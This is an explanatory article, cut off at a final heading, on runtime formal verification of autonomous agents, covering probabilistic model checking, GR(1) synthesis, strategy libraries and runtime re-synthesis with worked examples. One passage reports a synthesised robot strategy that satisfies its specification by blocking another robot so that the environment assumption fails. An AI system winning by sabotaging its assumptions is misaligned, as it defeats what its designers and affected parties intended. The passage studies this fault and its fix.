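# Runtime formal verification of autonomous agents: synthesising strategies at decision points

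## Models, properties and strategies: what is computed at a decision point

Runtime formal verification of autonomous agents uses mathematical proof, while an agent is operating, to establish that what it does next will meet a stated requirement. An autonomous agent is any system that chooses its own actions, such as a delivery robot, a ship without a crew, a web application that picks its own suppliers, or a program built around a language model. In formal verification, an engineer describes a system as a mathematical object, writes the requirement in a logic, and runs a model checker, a program that examines every behaviour the description allows. Traditionally the engineer does this once, before the system goes into service. Over the past fifteen years or so, researchers have moved some, and sometimes all, of that work to the decision point, the moment when the agent must choose among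 actions or reconsider a choice it has already made.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) review 25 years of applications and describe a clear shift from verifying fixed models towards synthesising controllers, which means computing the agent's behaviour from the requirement instead of checking behaviour that somebody else designed. The shift is most obvious in robotics, where people, unreliable sensors and faulty motors make the outcome of an action uncertain.

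### Four kinds of model

A formal model describes the states that the agent and its environment can be in, and how they move between them. The simplest kind, a transition system, consists of a set of states, including a starting state, with arrows for the possible moves and labels such as "goal" or "collision" on the states where those facts hold. It doesn't record how likely each move is, but it is enough for some robots. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) built a small robot that models a snapshot of its immediate surroundings when it senses an obstacle. An onboard model checker then tries to prove that no path gets around the obstacle. If it finds such a path, it returns it as a counterexample, which the robot uses as its plan. The method assumes that nothing else in the scene moves.

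A Markov chain gives each arrow between states a probability, and the probabilities on the arrows leaving a state add up to 1. The next state is random, and no one chooses it. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of actions. It consists of a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, and a function δ, where δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a small grid. In one cell, the robot can choose to go east or southeast. If it chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

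A strategy, called a policy or controller in other literatures, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each decision state. It may depend on the whole history of the run and may choose actions at random, though often it needs to do neither. Kwiatkowska and Parker explain in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that fixing a strategy removes every open choice and turns the MDP into a Markov chain. A question like "how likely is the robot to arrive?" has a single answer only once the strategy is fixed.

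In a stochastic game, other players make some of the choices. In the turn-based version, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker have a human operator choose the direction of travel and the robot choose its speed, so the robot's decision states are only those in which it picks the speed. An MDP assumes the environment behaves randomly with known probabilities, while a game allows for an opponent who does whatever is worst for the agent. A guarantee from a game is therefore harder to obtain, but it holds for a wider range of environment behaviour.

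### Properties and the two questions one can ask of them

Requirements come in temporal logic, a notation for statements about paths. Three operators carry most of the load:

- "always a" (written G a): a holds in every state of the path;
- "eventually a" (F a): the path reaches a state where a holds;
- "a until b" (a U b): the path reaches a state where b holds, and a holds in every state before that.

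"Until" is the basic temporal operator. "Eventually b" is the same as "true until b", and "always b" means that "not b" never holds. The operators can take step limits, so F≤10 goal, where F means "eventually", requires reaching the goal within ten steps. They can also be nested, as in the property "always, if the battery is low, eventually at the charger".

When the model includes chance, few useful properties are certain to hold, so the requirement puts a bound on a probability. P≥0.94 [eventually goal] holds if the paths that reach the goal have a total probability of at least 0.94. The running example in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) combines several such bounds. An agent on a grid must visit three goals in order. It has to reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, stay out of a later goal until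 it has visited the earlier ones (also at least 0.8), and avoid a patrolling obstacle with probability at least 0.7. On a new map, one stored controller scores 0.793 on an ordering requirement. This is below the 0.8 bound, so the system rejects the controller and has a language model write another, which scores 0.822.

The threshold therefore deserves as much attention as the proof. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on a simulated crewless ship, requiring that the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations stay below 0.95. A controller could meet that requirement with a 90% probability of a near-collision in that window. The case study is deliberately simplified, and nobody proposes using that threshold on a real ship, but it shows that readers learn little from the word "verified"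 unless they know which property was checked.

An MDP allows two different questions about the same formula, and readers new to the field tend to run them together. Verification asks whether P≥p holds under every possible strategy. Synthesis asks whether there is some strategy under which it holds, and if so, which. Kwiatkowska and Parker treat the two as duals because the computation is nearly the same:

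- verification succeeds if the minimum probability over all strategies is at least p;
- synthesis succeeds if the maximum probability over all strategies is at least p, and a strategy that attains the maximum is an answer.

In a stochastic game the two questions merge. The agent needs one strategy that meets the bound against every strategy of its opponent.

### Three activities under one name

"Runtime verification" is an unfortunate label, since people use it for three quite different things.

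In most of the literature, runtime verification means monitoring. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the analysis of execution traces, the records of what a system has done so far, against formal specifications. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor as a device that follows the trace step by step and outputs true, false or inconclusive. For the property "no error ever occurs", the verdict is inconclusive while events look normal, because an error may still come. At the first error it becomes false and stays false. It can become true only if the monitor also has a model which implies that errors are no longer possible. The great advantage of monitoring is that it can work without a model, so it suits systems whose internal workings nobody can describe. *Multi-Aspect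 Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents in defence staff work, where the language models are bought-in components. Each written policy clause is split into several aspects, and each aspect is monitored over a stream of events.

However, a monitor is of little use to an agent that is about to choose. It checks a single run, which cannot establish whether P≥0.94 [eventually goal] holds, because one run shows only whether the robot reached the goal that time, not how likely it was to do so. Ferrando and Malvone (2022) also point out, in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, that when one execution satisfies a property, this does not guarantee that future executions will.

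Other authors use "runtime verification" to mean model checking of a current model. The system updates the model from its observations, and a checker works out whether the requirement holds over everything that could happen next. The answer can therefore be "no" before anything has gone wrong. *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2012) uses the term in this sense. *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gerasimou, 2016) adds "quantitative", which makes the meaning a little clearer.

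The remaining activity is synthesis, which produces a new strategy from the current model. Ujma (2015) does this with stochastic games in *On Verification and Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems at Runtime*. In practice, the same tool, usually PRISM or Storm, often checks the old strategy first and searches for a new one if the check fails.

### Why a proof can lapse when the software has not changed

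What does it take for any of this to count as proof that an agent will behave? Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, answer with a condition that they take over from the requirements engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson:

S, D ⊨ R

S is the specification, which fixes how the machine behaves. D is the set of assumptions about how the machine's environment behaves. R is the set of requirements, which concern results in the world, not the machine's internals. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so R holds whenever the machine behaves as in S and the environment behaves as in D. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a medical-assistance system in which D contains the failure rates of outside services.

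D is one of the premises of the proof. If the environment drifts from D to some other behaviour D′, the theorem remains true but no longer applies, and R may fail even though the code is unchanged and still does exactly what S prescribes. According to Calinescu and colleagues, a released system can also go wrong because the code does not implement S or because R never captured what users wanted. Developers can repair those faults offline, at their own pace, but a system that has to keep running cannot be taken offline each time its environment changes. Calinescu and colleagues reserve the term "self-adaptive" for software that responds to a change in D by itself, by finding a new specification S′ for which S′, D′ ⊨ R.

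D may change because the world varies, or because the developers never knew it well and the system has now learned more about it. The formula and the remedy are the same in both cases. Updating D also makes early warning possible. Calinescu and colleagues distinguish violations that the system detects in the operation the requirement covers from violations that it predicts. It predicts a violation when a failure in one operation worsens the estimate for a shared component, and the updated model then breaks a requirement about another operation that has not yet failed.

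### A robot at a junction

A small example illustrates most of the mechanism. A robot at a junction must reach a goal with probability at least 0.94, written P≥0.94 [eventually goal]. It can go through a door, which succeeds with probability 0.95, or take a corridor of two segments, each of which it crosses with probability 0.98. If an attempt fails, the robot is stuck permanently.

As an MDP this has four states: junction, mid-corridor, goal and stuck. Only the junction is a decision state with a real choice in it, since at mid-corridor the robot can only go on. To find the best strategy, the synthesiser gives every state a value V, the highest probability of reaching the goal from there. The goal has value 1 and the stuck state 0. For the rest,

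V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′),

the sum running over the possible next states s′. Working backwards, mid-corridor has value 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. At the junction the corridor is worth 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 and the door 0.95. The maximum is 0.9604, so synthesis picks the corridor. (The door would also have met the requirement. Tools normally compute the best strategy, which is one way of finding an adequate one.)

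Before the robot sets off, the second segment's success probability drops to 0.90, perhaps because somebody has stacked boxes in it. The corridor's success probability is now 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882.

| | Second segment at 0.98 | Second segment at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Corridor | 0.9604 | 0.882 |
| Does every strategy meet 0.94? | yes | no |
| Strategy that synthesis returns | corridor | door |

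In the notation of Calinescu and colleagues, S is "take the corridor", D is the list of success probabilities, and the boxes have changed D to D′. A monitor would report nothing, because the robot has not moved. Model checking the old strategy in the new model gives a success probability of 0.882, which does not meet the requirement. Synthesising a new strategy gives S′, "take the door", which meets the requirement with a success probability of 0.95.

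If the boxes had appeared when the robot was already at mid-corridor, no strategy would have met the requirement of 0.94. Going on would have succeeded with probability 0.90. Going back to the door would have succeeded with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, assuming the robot can turn round and crosses the first segment as reliably as before.

The choice of model can have the same effect. Suppose a caretaker sometimes locks the door, but how often is unknown. If the designer treats the caretaker as an opponent in a stochastic game, the guaranteed value of the door falls to 0, because the worst-case caretaker always locks it. With the boxes in place, the best guarantee is 0.882, and synthesis returns no strategy.

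An engineer could have planned for the boxes in advance. The corridor is better than the door whenever the second segment's probability exceeds 0.95 / 0.98, about 0.969, and the robot could be programmed with that rule at the factory. Much of the disagreement in the field is about whether engineers can still plan ahead like this for a map with hundreds of segments, any of which may change.

### Three positions and the runtime loop

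One approach is to verify the agent before deployment. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a model checker checks the agent's entire program offline, so verification does not slow the agent in operation. Another approach is to build a model from the agent's current state and synthesise a strategy whenever a decision is due. The reason, according to Ujma, is that some of the relevant information exists only once the system is running. The third approach lets an unverified decider, such as a learned controller, choose the action, and computes only how risky each available action is so that a shield can block the dangerous ones. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this calculation in the time between two decision states.

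Synthesis at the decision point runs as a loop. Calinescu and colleagues use the loop from autonomic computing, whose stages are monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and Vázquez and colleagues build on the same four stages. Five steps fit better for an agent that makes decisions one after another, because the time between decisions needs its own step.

1. Detect. A trigger starts an invocation, one run of the model checker or synthesiser. The robot has reached a junction, or a sensor reading no longer fits the model, or a fixed interval has passed.

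2. Rebuild. The system updates the formal model from what it has observed. The robots in *The STRANDS Project* (2016) logged the duration and success of every trip along every edge of their building map, and software turned the logs into the probabilities and travel times of an MDP. The junction's 0.98 and 0.90 would come from records of this kind.

3. Compute. The tool checks the present strategy against the property, or synthesises another. In the ship study of Vázquez and colleagues the tool first checks the model that starts from the ship's current situation. If the check fails, it closes off the worst-scoring situation, recomputes, and repeats until no violation remains or it reaches a limit (four situations in the experiments). This produced a controller without violations in 14 of 20 disturbed scenarios. In the other six the loop ended with no answer, which any design has to provide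 for.

4. Enact. The agent puts the strategy into effect: the robot turns towards the door. The world has had steps 2 and 3 in which to move on.

5. Wait. The agent follows the strategy until the next trigger. Meanwhile the proof covers the environment as it stood at step 2. If somebody stacks the boxes during this step and no trigger fires, the robot drives into the corridor with a guarantee of 0.9604 and a real chance of 0.882.

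## Proving strategies before deployment and selecting among them at runtime

At the junction, the boxes invalidated the proof because the model allowed only one value for the second segment. An engineer who prefers to finish the proving before deployment could argue that the model was too narrow. If it had allowed either segment to become blocked at any time, and the synthesiser had still found a strategy that reaches the goal, the proof would have covered boxes in the corridor and the robot would not have needed a new one. In the notation S, D ⊨ R, this engineer chooses a D so broad that the real environment is unlikely to fall outside it.

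Proving strategies before deployment has several advantages. A finished strategy is a table, or a small automaton with some memory, so the agent only looks up its next action. No solver runs in the field, so the agent can't miss a deadline waiting for one. Engineers can inspect, simulate and test the exact strategy the agent will use. If no adequate strategy exists, the team finds out before deployment, when it can still respond. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists some options: revise the requirement, add assumptions about the environment, or give the robot new skills. The simulated ship of Vázquez and colleagues had none of these options in the six scenarios for which its loop found no controller.

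### Synthesis as a game against the environment

To cover so many possible events, engineers use reactive synthesis, which treats the agent and its environment as players in a game that never ends. This is a turn-based stochastic game without the probabilities, played on a graph whose vertices are the possible situations. The agent's strategy wins if the requirement holds on every infinite path that can result, whatever the environment chooses.

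Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, use the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot in a flat with several doors. A vertex records where the robot is and which doors are open. The robot moves itself, and the environment moves the doors. Since no robot can clean behind a door that never opens, the requirement has to be conditional: if every door opens again and again, the robot visits every room again and again. As a formula,

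(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) ⇒ (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

G F a ("always eventually a") means that a holds infinitely often. Here the environment assumption aᵢ stands for "door i is open", and the guarantee gⱼ stands for "the robot is in room j". Requirements of this form are called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". Many versions also allow plain "always" conditions, such as "the battery never runs empty", as assumptions or guarantees.

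The restricted shape greatly reduces the computation needed for synthesis. For unrestricted temporal logic, that computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the requirement, while for GR(1) it grows with the square of the size of the graph. The graph can still be enormous. Every yes-or-no fact in the model doubles the number of possible situations, so ten doors that can each be open or closed give 1,024 combinations.

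### How a winning strategy can be useless

Krishna and colleagues identify three faults in standard GR(1) synthesis, and all of them show up in the flat.

One is excessive caution, because the strategy must win against any environment behaviour that satisfies the assumptions. The environment can, for ever, open each door while the robot is at the far end of the flat and shut it as the robot approaches. This satisfies the assumption that every door opens infinitely often, but the robot never gets through. The synthesiser therefore reports that no winning strategy exists, even though no real door behaves this way. The caretaker at the junction had a similar effect once the designer treated him as an opponent.

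Another is empty success. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a single door that jams shut for good makes the whole formula true. The robot may then stop cleaning even the rooms it can still reach. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes the same problem on a chip, where an arbiter decides which of two components may use a shared bus. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, must never grant both at once, and must grant nothing while the bus is locked. To make this achievable, the specification assumes that the bus is never locked. If somebody locks it even once, the specification no longer requires anything of the arbiter. It may even grant both requests at once, although avoiding that doesn't depend on the bus being unlocked.

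Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may write assumptions to make synthesis succeed rather than to describe the environment faithfully. Even designers who try to be faithful can get assumptions wrong. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) assumed that the forklift's distance sensor would read clear when the forklift turned. The designers inspected the synthesised controller and were satisfied with it, but in a corner of the room the real forklift turned, faced another wall, and stopped. A weaker assumption, that turning eventually leads to a clear reading, was still too strong. Under that assumption, the forklift turned once and then waited for the obstacle to disappear. Offline proof has the advantage that people can inspect a controller before use, but inspection doesn't help much when the inspectors share the designers' mistaken assumptions.

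Another fault is that the agent can win by breaking the assumptions itself. The vacuum robot, for example, could park beside a door forever and keep it from opening. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that this happens in practice. Two robots share a maze of two rows and three columns, in which only the middle column connects the rows. One robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two corners, so it always clears the middle eventually. The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the other to go up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The strategy is formally correct because the other robot can no longer reach its own goal, which makes the assumption false.

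Majumdar and colleagues fix this by requiring that, after every finite history, the environment still has some way to meet its recurring assumptions. Their algorithm then finds the desired strategy, in which the robots take turns in the middle column. The computation required still grows with the square of the graph's size. This solves the sabotage problem well offline, but the resulting strategy may still let the robots stop pursuing their goals once a door jams, and it still has to work when a door closes just as a robot reaches it.

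### Leaving a few numbers open

Offline proof can leave some details open until runtime, with the heavy computation done early and only a quick step left. In *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011) do this for Markov chains. They replace the probabilities that may change with variables, run the model checking once, and fill in the values while the system operates. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi (2016) give a fuller account in *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*. They named their tool WM, for "working mom", after the idea of cooking first and warming up later.

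The medical-assistance system of Calinescu and colleagues shows how it works. The system sends a patient's data to an analysis service. A successful analysis calls for an alarm with probability 0.12, and a separate alarm service sends it. One requirement says that when the system invokes the analysis service, the probability that a failed alarm follows must be at most 0.005. If y is the failure rate of the analysis service and x that of the alarm service, the probability is

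P₁ = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x

P₁ is the probability that the analysis succeeds and calls for an alarm, but the alarm fails. With x = 0.04 and y = 0.0015, P₁ is 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04 = 0.00479, just under the limit of 0.005. P₁ reaches the limit when x = 0.005 / (0.9985 × 0.12), or about 0.0417, so the system violates its requirement if the alarm service's failure rate rises from 4% to 4.2%.

At runtime the system only has to redo this multiplication when its estimate of x or y changes. If the result exceeds the limit, the system can look for a replacement among the alarm services that other providers offer. With the same analysis service, any alarm service that fails less than 4.17% of the time would meet the limit. The formula is simple, so the main difficulty is estimating x accurately. Telling a failure rate of 4.17% from one of 4% with reasonable confidence takes about 50,000 observed alarms.

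The formula also shows that P₁ is much more sensitive to x than to y. A small change in x moves P₁ by about 0.12 times that change, while a small change in y moves it by only 0.0048 times that change, in the opposite direction. A less reliable analysis service makes this requirement easier to meet, since a failed analysis never triggers an alarm that could fail. A separate requirement limits the probability of any service failure to 0.14. Filieri and colleagues automate this kind of sensitivity analysis so that a system can identify the component most responsible for a violation.

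Most models contain loops, so multiplying probabilities along a single path is not enough. The general method uses two matrices. Q holds the probabilities of moving between states in which the process is still running, and R holds the probabilities of moving from those states to final states. The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, gives the expected number of visits to each running state. Multiplying it by R gives the probability of ending in each final state. When some entries are letters, the results are fractions of polynomials in those letters. Computing these fractions is slow, but it is done only once. In the tests by Filieri and colleagues, it never took more than five minutes for models with 100 states and up to 45 unknown probabilities.

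Filieri and colleagues then measured the runtime step on 128 random Markov chains of 50 to 500 states, with about 40 unknown probabilities each. Evaluating the formula took nearly constant time as the models grew, while the ordinary checkers PRISM and MRMC took orders of magnitude longer and slowed quickly. Even so, they consider the ordinary checkers' times reasonable for many applications. The formulas are worth the trouble when the environment changes very fast, or when the computer is as small as a node in a sensor network.

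Filieri and colleagues state two conditions that must hold. The engineers must know in advance which probabilities can change, and these must be a small fraction of the total. Agents that make choices face a further limit, because a Markov chain contains no choices and each formula therefore covers only one strategy. Two formulas are enough at the junction, but a map with 30 two-way junctions has over a billion strategies, so preparing a formula for each is impractical.

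### Switching between finished strategies

A smaller library can be enough if the agent accepts a nearly optimal strategy. *Near-Optimal Reactive Synthesis Incorporating Runtime Information* (Bharadwaj, Vinod and colleagues, 2020) describes a service robot that has to keep finding a person in a building without running out of battery. The person is always in one of three rooms, and the robot uses past sightings to estimate the probability of each room. For each room, the designers synthesise a strategy that is optimal if the person is certainly there. At runtime the robot chooses among these three strategies.

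Every stored strategy satisfies the full GR(1) requirement whatever the probabilities are. A bad estimate therefore delays the robot but cannot make it run out of power or give up the search. In the medical system, by contrast, a bad estimate of x can hide a violation.

Expected search time measures how well a stored strategy handles probabilities it was not computed for. It is the average of the strategy's times to the three rooms, weighted by their probabilities. No strategy can beat the same weighted average of the shortest possible times to each room, which the robot would achieve if it were told where to go. A stored strategy within some margin ε of this ideal is therefore also within ε of the true optimum. Bharadwaj and colleagues set ε at 3.2. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the stored strategy takes 10.4 time units on average, while a freshly computed one would take 9.5. For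 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, no stored strategy is within ε of the ideal. The best of them takes 13.6 units and a fresh one 11.1, so the robot searches for almost a quarter longer than necessary.

Switching between strategies can itself keep a robot from reaching its goals. Suppose one strategy visits the kitchen first, another visits the office first, and the estimates keep changing. A robot that always switches to the strategy with the better estimate could stay in the hallway forever, even though either strategy alone would reach both rooms. The switching rule prevents this by letting the robot change strategy only after it has visited every recurring goal under the current one, and only in a state from which the new strategy also wins. If the robot switches infinitely often, it therefore reaches all its goals infinitely often, and if it stops switching, the last strategy reaches them. However,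 the rule can delay a useful switch. The service robot's only recurring goal is meeting the person, so it must finish its present search before it can act on better information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues justify this approach by saying that synthesising again online is not computationally feasible in real-time applications. Their second example is an air-traffic controller for three landing sites, where each strategy took 213 seconds to compute on a laptop processor. That would be too slow for a robot in a corridor, but it may be fast enough for the air traffic in their simulation, where the pattern of landing requests changed only twice, after 150 and 400 minutes. A new strategy would have been ready within four minutes of each change. Switching among three stored strategies cut delays substantially compared with a fixed strategy, though re-synthesis would have cut them further. The performance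 bound doesn't apply in this example because the controller minimises the worst delay rather than an average.

### Learning which assumptions hold

The stored strategies so far all rely on the same assumptions. With the door jammed, the agent must instead give up on the room behind it and keep cleaning the rest, which requires a different strategy. Earlier researchers developed "robust" strategies, which meet as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail, but these still treat the environment as an opponent. Combining them with a ban on sabotage takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees. Krishna and colleagues avoid this by splitting the work between the design phase and runtime.

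In the design phase, their tool, Grace, builds a library with one strategy for every subset of the assumptions. In the flat, that is one strategy for every set of doors that might keep opening. Each strategy achieves as many guarantees as possible for its set, and each is "graceful", meaning that it never stops the environment from being able to meet all the assumptions. Grace solves a game for every combination of a set of guarantees and a set of assumptions, starting with the largest sets of guarantees. It keeps the first strategy it finds for each position and set of doors, which is therefore the best available.

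At runtime the robot has to estimate which doors will keep opening. No finite observation can settle this, because a door that has been shut for a week may still open tomorrow. A monitor gives each door's assumption a score that approaches 1 if the door keeps opening and 0 if it stops. For every set of doors, the robot takes the lowest score inside the set and subtracts either the highest score outside it or γ = 1/ln(3 + t), whichever is larger, where t is the number of steps so far. Including γ keeps the robot from committing too early. If the result is v, the set gets the weight (1 + v)/(1 − v). A separate monitor for "any door opens" covers the possibility that all of them stay shut. The robot divides each weight by the total to get a probability, and at each of its moves it draws a strategy from the library with those probabilities.

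If two doors have scores of 0.9 and 0.2 after 100 steps, and "any door" has a score of 0.9, the correction γ is about 0.216. The set containing only the first door gets v = 0.9 − 0.216 = 0.684 and a weight of 5.33. The set of both doors gets v = 0.2 − 0.216 = −0.016 and a weight of 0.97. The other two possibilities get weights below 0.2. About 81% of the time, the robot therefore behaves as if only the first door works, and about 15% of the time as if both work. It keeps testing the second door, but less and less often if the door stays shut.

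Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the robot ends up using the right strategy almost all the time: the probability of drawing the one for the true set of doors tends to 1. The theorem rests on two assumptions about the environment:

- which doors keep opening does not depend on what the robot does, provided its strategy is graceful;
- for any fixed strategy of the robot, there is a limit on how long each of those doors stays shut between openings, although the robot need not know the limit.

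The limit on waiting times seems mild for most homes. The independence assumption is more doubtful, because people react to robots. For example, a resident might shut the study door whenever the vacuum cleaner comes near, which is close to the hostile environment that the assumption rules out.

The theorem also covers only the long run. It allows the robot to make irreversible mistakes early on, and requires only that it do as well as possible in the part of the graph where it ends up. This hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, but a robot that can drive off a step while it is still learning about the doors needs a separate safety requirement that holds from the start. "Infinitely often" is also a weak guarantee. For a coin-matching game, Krishna and colleagues describe a simpler scheme that tries each option in turn for longer and longer periods. This scheme satisfies the formula even though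 successes become ever rarer.

They tested Grace on twelve benchmarks against a version of the older robust method with the ban on sabotage added. Grace was faster on eight of them and finished all twelve. To measure learning, they simulated each benchmark 100 times and counted the steps until the probability of the right strategy passed 0.99 and stayed there. The averages ranged from 72 to 274 steps, which is quick for a bus arbiter but slow for a robot whose steps are trips between rooms. Three benchmarks came in two sizes, with two or three assumptions and as many guarantees:

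| Benchmark | Grace, size 2 | Grace, size 3 | Older method, size 3 | Steps to learn, size 2 | Steps to learn, size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 6.5 s | 245 s | 281 s | 83 | 206 |
| Lift | 6.3 s | 275 s | 390 s | 97 | 198 |
| Scheduler | 7.0 s | 2,787 s | over one hour | 124 | 274 |

The most worrying result is the increase in solving time from size 2 to size 3. Adding one assumption and one guarantee multiplied Grace's time by about 38 for the buffer and almost 400 for the scheduler, even though the largest graph in the test had only 54 vertices. The number of games to solve doubles with every assumption and every guarantee, so a flat with ten doors and ten rooms would need over a million games, each on a far larger graph. Krishna and colleagues present the experiments as a sign that the theory has practical content, and the results support that, but they don't yet suggest that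 a library can cover a real building.

### Changes that nobody prepared for

More computing power would help with the size of a library, but not with changes that its designers left out. The formula for P₁ accepts any value of x, but it no longer describes the system if the alarm service starts sending alarms through a second, unreliable provider, because that adds states and arrows to the Markov chain. Similarly, the service robot's strategies all assume that the person is in one of three rooms, so none of them guarantees a visit if she moves to a fourth. Grace has a strategy for every set of doors on its plan of the flat, but none for a doorway added after the plan was made.

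Designers can add strategies to the library whenever they think of another case. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest doing this offline until the library covers every possible set of probabilities, though they have not shown when this process ends. The approach works for a range of values that someone has already specified, but listing all the ways a building can change is much harder.

When the environment violates an assumption, the method of Georgescu and colleagues takes the recorded violation, searches for weaker assumptions consistent with it, and weakens the guarantees only as far as necessary for a strategy to exist. For the bus arbiter, an earlier repair method had dropped both the assumption that the bus is never locked and the guarantee that a locked bus grants nothing. Georgescu and colleagues show that all the original guarantees remain achievable if the arbiter assumes only that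 the bus always becomes available again eventually. In their five case studies, the method found repairs that kept every guarantee. The new assumption is still a guess, since nobody can tell from one recorded lock whether every future lock will end. The arbiter also needs a new strategy, which somebody has to synthesise after the system has gone into service.

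## Rebuilding the model and synthesising a new strategy at each decision point

If someone would have to synthesise a new strategy after the arbiter goes into service, the system could instead do so itself each time its circumstances change. Supporters of this online approach argue that engineers cannot know or prepare for everything in advance. Ujma gives the example of a web service's response time, which drifts, so a value measured before deployment soon becomes wrong. Engineers can easily foresee other variables, such as a robot's battery level, but these can take too many values to prepare for each one.

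Lehmann, Rogalla and colleagues (2021), in *Online Strategy Synthesis for Safe and Optimized Control of Steerable Needles*, argue that safety is needed only along the course the real system takes. An offline proof has to cover every situation the agent could meet, whereas a proof computed at runtime covers only what could happen soon afterwards, so its model can leave out most of the world. But each guarantee is local, and a long mission depends on a chain of them.

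### Checking the alternatives again

The medical-assistance system of Calinescu and colleagues is a modest version of the idea. A monitoring component updates its estimates of the services' failure rates by Bayesian learning, which combines an earlier estimate with new observations. A model checker then checks the updated Markov chain against all the requirements. If the chain fails any requirement, the checker tests the other available combinations of services, and the system switches to one that passes. With three alarm services and three analysis services, there are nine Markov chains to check.

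The system has to check every requirement each time because a change that helps with one can harm another. Besides the limits on failures, the expected cost of handling a request must not exceed 10. A call to the current analysis service costs 9.3 and a call to the alarm service costs 2.5. A more reliable alarm service would lower P₁, but if it charges much more, it could push the expected cost over the limit.

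Calinescu and colleagues used the same approach to manage power consumption and to allocate resources in data centres, and found the overheads acceptable for small and medium-sized systems. This is an easy kind of planning, though, because the checker picks from a list of existing services and never works out a new sequence of actions.

### A game with gaps in it

Ujma has the running system compute the behaviour itself. The framework consists of the system, its environment, a monitoring module and a verification module, and it works as follows:

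1. Before deployment, an engineer writes a stochastic game between the system and a hostile environment, and leaves some of its numbers open. This describes a whole family of games, one for each way of filling the gaps.
2. At regular intervals, the monitoring module measures the environment and turns the measurements into values for the gaps.
3. The verification module fills the gaps, builds the game, and synthesises a strategy that meets the property whatever the hostile player does.
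4. The system follows this strategy until the measured values change, and then the cycle starts again from the new values.

The framework assumes that the system can observe the environment's behaviour fully and measure its parameters.

The thesis's running case study is StockPriceViewer, an open-source phone application that shows current prices for a portfolio of stocks. Several online providers offer these prices, and they differ in speed and reliability. The application has to choose a provider for each stock so as to minimise the expected time to update the whole portfolio. A script on a server queries every provider once a second and records whether the query succeeded and how long it took. It averages the results over five minutes, so that a brief spike doesn't change the strategy, and passes the averages to PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for stochastic games.

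The hostile player moves after a failed request. It can let the application try again, up to a fixed number of times, or block the application from that provider. Blocking is a realistic risk because an application that sends hundreds of queries a second looks like a bot. The game is solved for the worst case, so there is no need to estimate how likely a block is.

To solve the game, the synthesiser computes V(s), the expected time still needed from state s. In the application's decision states,

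V(s) = the minimum over providers a of [r(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the provider's response time. In the environment's states, the synthesiser takes the maximum over the environment's moves instead.

Suppose the agent has one price left to fetch. Provider A answers in 100 milliseconds but fails one time in ten, while provider B takes 200 milliseconds and never fails. If A fails, the environment's worst move is to block A, which leaves only B. The expected time when starting with A is therefore 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 120 milliseconds, against 200 with B, so the strategy starts with A. If A slows to 190 milliseconds, its expected time rises to 210 and the next strategy starts with B, although A still answers faster.

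The number of stocks is also one of the gaps. When the user adds a stock, the next game has more states, which a precomputed formula like the one for P₁ could not account for. The number of states grows in proportion to the number of stocks, but much faster with the number of retries. For three providers and 60 stocks, the game has 2,881 states if it allows one retry and 28,897 if it allows three. Much of the thesis is therefore about speed. Ujma reuses the previous model when building the next, and explores only part of a game when that is enough. Another chapter develops strategies that permit several actions in a state, in case one becomes unavailable.

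The framework can fill gaps in the model at runtime, but it can't change the model's structure. Ujma derived the game by hand from the application's source code, with separate versions for three and four providers, so an engineer would have to add a fifth. There is also little evidence for the complete cycle. In the reported trial on a phone, the application ran for five minutes without recomputing its strategy, so the trial tested how the application handles failing providers but not the repeated measuring and synthesising that the framework is for.

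### A model checker inside a small robot

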